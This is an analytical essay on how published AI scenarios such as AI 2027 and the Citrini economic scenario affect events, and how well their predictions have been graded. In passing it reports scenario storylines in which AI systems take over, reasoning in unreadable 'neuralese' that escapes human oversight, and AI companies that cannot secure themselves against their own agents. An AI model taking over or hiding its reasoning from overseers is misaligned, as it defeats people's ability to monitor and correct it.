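Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AI can change what it predicts, because people who make decisions about AI read it. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. An optimistic forecast can speed up development by attracting money and talent, but it can also alarm regulators, who may slow development down. A pessimistic forecast may discourage investors or make officials complacent.

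Sarma and colleagues' main example of a forecast that changed events is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. The American chip industry later built its technology roadmaps around this trend, which let companies, investors and governments plan together. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. The forecast was useful because it coordinated people who all wanted the same thing. Shared expectations about AI could similarly help people schedule safety research and regulation. But Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles, so their mistakes may reinforce each other.

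A story about a race can be self-fulfilling, like Moore's law, but with a worse result. If OpenBrain's executives expect DeepCent to race, they have more reason to race themselves, and DeepCent's executives can reason the same way about them. If both have read the same scenario, each also knows what the other was led to expect. Both companies could then hurry, even if both would have preferred to go slowly.

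Sun put this worry to Kokotajlo, who said it keeps him up at night a bit. He fears that AI companies will quote *AI 2027* to investors to raise money, and use the scenario's Chinese rival to justify cutting corners on safety. But he thinks *AI 2027* changes their behaviour little, because companies that want to race would find another justification without it. He also argues that the public has to know about the danger to avoid it. He compares silence to refusing to tell the passengers of a bus that it is heading for a cliff, for fear that the driver will accelerate.

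The first reply is plausible for companies that already have billions of dollars at stake. It is in slight tension with the second, since a story that can't persuade executives may not persuade anyone else either. The two are consistent if the public and most politicians are still undecided, as they probably were in 2025. But undecided politicians could also conclude that their country must win the race. Richard Ngo's criticism of *AI 2040*, that its emphasis on a race reinforces a harmful idea, applies to these readers. A writer can reduce the risk by showing what the winner would lose and by describing a workable alternative in as much detail as the race.

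Scenarios may also affect AI systems, because companies train them on text from the internet. Sun wondered whether Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved strangely because it had learned from stories about strange chatbots. A model trained on *AI 2027* might similarly learn that AI systems take over. Kokotajlo thinks companies should remove such stories from the training data, but that nobody should trust a system whose good behaviour depends on their removal. This is a good answer about superintelligence, but it leaves open whether the stories make today's models slightly worse. Researchers could test this by training similar models with and without them.

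A scenario can also prevent the events it describes. If a government reads a scenario about a theft, improves security and prevents the theft, the scenario looks wrong even though it was useful. Careless writers can exploit this by claiming credit for any disaster that doesn't happen. To make such claims testable, writers should say which reactions their scenario assumes, as the British Government Office for Science does when it assumes no new AI policy. Anyone who later credits the scenario should be able to name who acted differently because of it.

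### The Citrini sell-off

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario about AI and the economy written with the investor Alap Shah. It is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

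The story describes a feedback loop. AI improves, so companies dismiss office workers and spend the savings on more AI. The dismissed workers buy less, which reduces other companies' sales, so those companies replace more of their own staff. One of the first companies affected is ServiceNow, a real company that charges for its software by the number of users. When its customers cut 15% of their workers, they cancel 15% of their licences, and ServiceNow then cuts its own staff to pay for AI. Later, AI agents that shop for people always look for the cheapest delivery and the lowest payment fee, which hurts DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express.

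On Monday, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by more than 800 points. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the essay the primary reason. According to Oninvest, every stock that Citrini named fell by several percent that day. In *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Linas credits the essay with moving the Dow and lists falls of 6.6% for DoorDash, 9% for the investment firm KKR and almost 13% for IBM.

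These figures show that prices fell after publication, but they don't show that the essay caused the fall. The essay came out while the stock market was closed, so other weekend events affected prices at the same time on Monday morning. The market was also already nervous, as DePorre himself says, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) counts several waves of selling over AI in the previous year or so. Bloomberg says only that the essay may have partly caused the dip. A commentator at TheStreet Pro noted that the site had discussed the same fears for some time, and that Citrini had added a specific timeline. Earlier in February, the AI executive Matt Shumer had published an essay warning office workers about their jobs, which got 85 million views according to Fortune (2026).

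The case that the essay lowered share prices is strongest for the companies it names. Citrini gave investors a new and specific reason to worry about DoorDash, so it would be surprising if the essay had no effect on the company's shares. Testing this would still require comparing DoorDash with similar companies that Citrini left out, and checking for other news about each. None of these accounts does that, and none estimates how much of the 800-point fall the essay caused. It is reasonable to conclude that the essay contributed to the fall, by an unknown amount.

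Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the reaction to Citrini's scenario with the reaction to the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*. He says the play made thousands of Americans panic about a Martian invasion, even though the broadcasters occasionally told listeners it was fiction. Citrini's disclaimer was as clear as the one on the radio, but investors still treated the scenario as news. They didn't have to believe it, because an investor who expected others to sell had a reason to sell first. Media historians have since argued that newspapers exaggerated the 1938 panic, and reports that the scenario moved the market may be exaggerated too, since they also make an appealing story.

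Other investors pushed back, and by Thursday Lichtenberg (2026) had reported a rebuttal from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Publishing the scenario had at least started an argument about its economics, which is one purpose of a scenario.

The sell-off could in theory have helped the scenario come true. In Citrini's story, companies whose shares have lost 40% to 60% come under pressure from their boards, cut staff and buy AI. A fall in share prices caused by the essay would create some of the same pressure. But a one-day fall is far smaller than the losses in the story, and a company would be unlikely to reorganise its workforce because of it. The effect would matter only if prices stayed low long enough to change what boards do.

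The sell-off immediately made one kind of warning sign less useful. An investor who read the essay on Sunday and decided to watch DoorDash's share price would have seen it drop on Monday, before AI agents had taken over people's shopping. The fall was likely whether or not the scenario was coming true, so it was weak evidence either way. Citrini's story also contains signs that readers can't move overnight, such as the number of unemployed people per job opening, which reaches about 1.7 in October 2026. That number changes when employers post or withdraw openings, when they hire or dismiss people, and when workers start or stop looking for jobs.

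## How published AI scenarios have fared

A published scenario can succeed in three ways: its events happen, its warning signs help people tell which future is coming, or someone finds or uses a lever because of it. Most reviews of AI scenarios check only the events, because a reviewer can do that with the text and a search engine. But a scenario can get most events right and still not help an official, so each kind of success needs its own grade.

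### The record of "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo wrote the scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) lists 35 predictions from the scenario's first three years and grades each one.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
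| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The review gives totals of eight and six for the last two columns, which is an addition error.) Overall, 54% of Kokotajlo's predictions were fully right, but the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader also rated the difficulty of each prediction and rated none of the failed ones easy.

The grader spent about an hour on the assessment, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Lifland did not check every item and does not endorse all the scores.

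Collier (2026) reviewed the scenario with Kokotajlo himself in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table lists four successes and four failures from the two reviews.

| Prediction | What happened | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue pays back training costs within about a year (2023) | OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion by the end of 2023 | Right, according to both reviews |
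| The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations (2024) | Grok-2 took about 3 × 10²⁵ | Among the most impressive, according to the outside grader |
| Developers make models work longer on an answer instead of making them bigger (2025) | Reasoning models and AI agents spread | Right, according to Collier |
| The age of the AI assistant begins (2026) | It did | Right, according to Collier and Kokotajlo |
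| New factories relieve the chip shortage (2024) | The shortage got worse | Wrong, according to both reviews |
| AI propaganda spreads widely (from 2024) | Much less of it appeared than he had feared | Wrong, according to Kokotajlo, who is unsure how much goes unseen |
| AI agents learn by playing games such as Diplomacy (2025) | Developers trained them on mathematics, programming and web research | Wrong, according to Kokotajlo |
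| The internet splits into separate systems for rival political camps (2026) | It did not | Wrong, according to Collier and Kokotajlo |

Reviewers disagreed about some of the predictions. Kokotajlo had written that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The outside grader ranked this among his three most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a mistake and Kokotajlo agreed with her. Another prediction was that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024. The grader listed it among those that seemed furthest off, while a commenter thought it was exactly right. With 35 predictions, each disputed grade changes the share counted as correct by about three percentage points.

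The outside grader had the impression that the technical predictions did better than those about society. The table fits that impression, except for the prediction about games, where Kokotajlo foresaw capable agents but not how developers would train them. He rejects the broader criticism that he overestimates how fast AI spreads. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots in 2026, and says the real number is in the billions. Levers usually depend on what governments, companies and voters do, so a simple count of mistakes understates how much the ones about propaganda and political division matter to someone looking for levers.

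People also review this scenario partly because it did well. To judge scenario-writing as a method, someone would have to grade the other stories from the 2021 workshop where Kokotajlo began his.

### Is the world keeping pace with *AI 2027*?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), which estimated how fast AI was progressing relative to the story. A pace of 1 means a measure is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI was worth that much in October, so a rise that takes about two months in the scenario took about six, a pace of roughly a third.

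Other measures gave very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The team expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.

The project averaged the results within each category, then combined the categories, and arrived at 58% to 66%, or roughly 65%. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project rejected this method because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which it considers less informative than what AI can do. That choice is reasonable, but the headline figure depends heavily on how the predictions are weighted.

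The most dramatic events in *AI 2027* take place between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would take place after about 32 to 51 months, or between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and with that slowdown included, its model put the events between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The project judged most of the descriptions in *AI 2027* to be on schedule. Personal-assistant agents appeared in 2025 and struggled to find users, while programming agents became much more useful. The top American companies were closer together than in the scenario, up to two months apart instead of three to nine. The project admits that some of the correct descriptions, such as how developers train models to follow rules, were already true when it published them. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*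 objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model shares its makers' goals until something goes wrong. The scenario's ending depends mainly on such claims.

By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The team had also dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The rise from 65% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up.

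The August review was less favourable to the story's political predictions. In the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects and prioritises acquiring computing power. Lifland and colleagues think they would probably have heard if this had happened. In the story, OpenBrain is also secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, but they say Anthropic and OpenAI are not even secure against their own AI agents. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public cares about AI.

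### The reversal in November

Three months later, the team concluded that AI development was ahead of the scenario on one measure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7, a level *AI 2027* reaches five months later. Kokotajlo's model-based forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

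The whole team now thinks a company will probably have a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that the company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this earlier than his colleagues, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

This finding concerns a single quantity, which METR could estimate only roughly, so it should not replace the overall grade of 70–90%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then withheld the most important evidence as proprietary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the team was right to move its dates forward but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under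 50%.

At publication, Kokotajlo and Alexander warned that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were later. Those medians moved later still during 2025, then earlier again. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Anyone who used these medians to declare the scenario refuted or confirmed was relying on forecasts that could change again within months.

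### Outside checks

The AI Futures Project chose the predictions, the weights and the measures, so its grades need checking even though several were unflattering. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* reached a conclusion similar to that of the early self-assessment. In the discussion, a member of the scenario's team said the team's medians then ranged from about 2028 to 2033, and that they had begun writing a scenario with a longer timeline. Aaron Staley warned that OSWorld, a test of how well agents use computers, probably had serious grading problems, which would affect any check of the schedule that used it.

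Bettors also doubted the scenario's account of China. In Manifold's play-money market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, they gave a 9% chance that the Chinese government would nationalise AI research, but a 70% chance that the leading company's annual revenue would reach $45 billion.

Naam extends his criticism of METR's chart to the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, and argues that the gap between those forecasts and real research work widens every month. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so his evidence is weaker against a claim about Anthropic's overall speed.

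The underlying timeline model has other weaknesses, some of which its authors have acknowledged. A graph they published in April 2025 contained an error. By February 2026, METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published one. If progress keeps to the pace of *AI 2027*, that horizon would reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026 under their old model and about a year under their newer one. A measured horizon of three working weeks at that point would therefore be on schedule under the old model but far behind under the newer one.

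In August, the team added two other ways to estimate when AI would automate programming, using AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. The team explained that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The original model had estimated that a superhuman coder would arrive in December 2028, but Lifland had stayed with 2030 because he suspected that the model left something out. His caution looked right in August, but three months later he too expected a more advanced milestone in 2027.

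A complicated model can depend heavily on one or two estimates. A reader of the February grading recalled a retrospective on an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she had assumed that better methods would improve AI's efficiency by 30% a year, and the actual figure was 200%. That error and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to spoil the forecast.

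### Whether the warning signs were informative

*AI 2027* gives readers plenty to track, but in 2025 different measures led to different conclusions about its accuracy. Readers tracking only revenue would have concluded that the world was slightly ahead of the scenario, while those tracking SWE-bench would have thought the scenario was failing. Using several measures is safer, but only if readers decide beforehand how much weight to give each one.

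The most important sign, how much AI speeds up AI research, was also the hardest to measure. Much of the story depends on this speed-up, and in February the team put studies of it first on its list of things to watch. The team had predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times faster by the end of 2026. In February and August the speed-up looked far behind schedule, largely because the team had lowered its estimate for early 2025. It did so partly because of a randomised trial by METR in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. A team member explained in comments at Second Thoughts that the team had changed its mind more about the size of the speed-up than about how fast it was growing.

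By November, a closely related measure looked five months early. Research may have accelerated sharply, the earlier estimates may have been too low, or METR's estimates may be too high. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced their new forecasts more than anything else. So the scenario drew attention to the right quantity but did not provide a dependable way to measure it.

Measuring public concern raises a different problem. The team's chosen survey showed no increase, but the team thinks people obviously care more about AI than they did a year earlier, and wonders whether it should have picked a better measure. The team may be right, but if writers can replace a sign after an unwelcome result, the sign can never count against their scenario.

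None of this properly measures diagnostic value, because that requires a rival scenario with its own expectations. A critic's *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) partly provides one. It predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing especially scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". If METR is right, the second prediction already looks doubtful, though that depends on what "meaningfully" means.

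### Why Britain rewrote its scenarios

The Government Office for Science never offered its scenarios as predictions, so they need to be assessed differently. It replaced its 2023 set in June 2026, only 14 months after publishing it, although both sets look ahead to 2030.

The Government Office for Science's five critical uncertainties lasted better than the evidence under them. When the office reviewed the uncertainties, it decided that they still covered the main questions, but it rewrote all the evidence. It also made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, renamed several uncertainties, and moved constraints on AI development from ownership to capability.

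That evidence had quickly become outdated. The Office reports that AI could complete software tasks that take a human roughly 4 minutes about half the time in March 2024, and that by February 2026 the length of such tasks had grown to 12 hours, a 180-fold increase. The largest technology companies more than doubled their spending between 2023 and 2025. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model it had trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent, and American policy moved from safety towards growth.

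A set of AI scenarios may therefore stay useful for two or three years, even if it describes a much later date. Much of that time had passed before the public saw the first British set. The Office has tried to make the new set last longer by describing how humans and AI compare in 2030 instead of following individual models. A department could also review the evidence and warning signs every year, and change the underlying uncertainties only if a new one has become important.

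### Evidence of influence on decisions

Officials may hear about a scenario, say it changed their minds, or make a decision they would not have made without it. Only such a decision shows that someone used a lever because of the scenario, and it is the hardest of the three to document.

The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios are "in regular demand". This is plausible, since the Office would have had little reason to update the scenarios if nobody wanted them. But the Office is describing its own work, and it doesn't name any of the departments or policies in the foreword where it makes the claim. A department could provide much better evidence by publishing which policy it tested, the scenario in which the policy failed, and what it changed as a result.

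The best-known reader of *AI 2027* is probably JD Vance. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying a Guardian report, says that the vice-president appeared to refer to the scenario in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China. This is evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but not that it led Vance to support or oppose any policy. A reader could take the scenario as an argument for racing or for slowing down.

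The AI Futures Project also lists testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Senators invite witnesses for many reasons, and testimony alone doesn't show whether any senator changed a bill or a vote.

Other influence is still only a hope. Kokotajlo and Alexander would like AI researchers to remember *AI 2027* when they consider "neuralese", a design in which a model reasons in a form that people can't read. The researchers might then recognise it as the choice that doomed humanity in the story. If a company kept its model's reasoning readable for that reason, it would be using a lever from the scenario, and it could document this by recording why it made the decision.

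The 2026 slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic resemble events in AI scenarios, but the resemblance isn't enough to show that the scenarios influenced them. OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to a break-in and its own test results, which could have led to the same decision even if nobody had written *AI 2027*.

In the clearest documented case, writing a scenario led its own writers to a lever. While drafting *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project found that the pause it described needed verification equipment, and changed its view of what people should work on. In November 2026, it published proposals for companies to disclose verifiably how they divide their computing power, and for slowing AI by shifting that power away from research. Nobody has yet shown that a government or company adopted a lever because of the scenario.

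### Why accuracy and usefulness can come apart

A lever usually depends on only a few of a scenario's predictions, while a grader counts them all. Shell's planners showed managers a scenario with an oil supply disruption in 1975, about two years later than the real one. A manager who prepared for it immediately would still have been better off in 1973. The events in "China Wakes Up" have not happened on schedule, but AI companies that can't secure themselves against their own agents have good reason to improve their security anyway.

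An accurate scenario can fail to provide any lever if nobody could change the events it predicts. Someone in 2021 who believed every correct prediction in "What 2026 looks like" would have known that chatbots would make money and that developers would turn them into assistants. An investor could have used that knowledge, but a safety official would still have had to work out which decisions to influence, and might have spent the next few years preparing for a flood of propaganda.

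Removing detail to improve a scenario's score would make the scenario less useful. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story is valuable even when the story is unlikely. The prediction "AI companies will face security problems" would probably get a perfect grade, but it would not help anyone decide what to protect or by when.

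### A fair test of the method

No one has properly compared people who write scenarios with similar people who don't. The closest available comparisons are between forecasts on different questions. The State of AI Report, which ends each year with about ten predictions for the next, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 (48%) as fully right. The outside grader gave "What 2026 looks like" 54%. Kokotajlo was forecasting up to three years ahead instead of one, which is harder, but the two sets of predictions differ too much in difficulty for the six-point gap to mean anything.

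A survey of forecasters provides a slightly better comparison for *AI 2027*. The forecasters expected the best SWE-bench score to be 88% at the end of 2025, and it was 81%, so they were too optimistic, as *AI 2027* was. But they underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half, while *AI 2027* was close on the revenue of one company. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of the overshoot. Two questions are far too few to show that writing the scenario helped.

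A fair test could work like this:

1. Recruit people with similar knowledge of AI and divide them at random. One group writes scenarios, while the other spends the same number of hours making forecasts and listing levers and warning signs directly.
2. Before the events, have everyone register their predictions with probabilities. For each sign, they also state how likely it is in each of several agreed futures. For each lever, they name who would act, by when, and under what conditions it would help.
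3. Ask outsiders to rewrite all the entries in the same style, so that graders can't tell which group produced them.
4. Have at least two people grade each entry independently and publish how often they disagree.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a good format for predictions. For each of five subjects, it names an easier task that it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one that it gives about a 20% chance. Unlike a list of predictions without probabilities, enough predictions in this format let readers check whether the author was overconfident, by counting whether AI did roughly four in five of the easier tasks and one in five of the harder ones.

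The organisers could test the signs by telling a third group of forecasters about each one as it appears, and seeing which set improves that group's forecasts of later events. This test favours signs that are early and informative over signs that merely come true.

Levers are the hardest part to test. Suppose 20% of the levers proposed by people who wrote no scenarios prove useful, compared with 30% from people who did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the organisers would need nearly 300 levers from each group, and more if each person contributes several similar ones. Most levers will never be tried, so the organisers would also need experts to judge, without knowing who proposed each lever, whether a named actor could carry it out and what it would change.

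Governments could run a smaller trial much sooner. The Government Office for Science already offers to help departments apply its scenarios. If more departments ask than it can help at once, it could draw lots to decide which go first. It could have all of them write down their AI plans at the start and again six months later. If the departments that had the workshop changed their plans more, and could say which scenario prompted each change, the Office would have documented the workshop's influence. To find out whether the changes were improvements, it would still have to wait and see how the policies worked.
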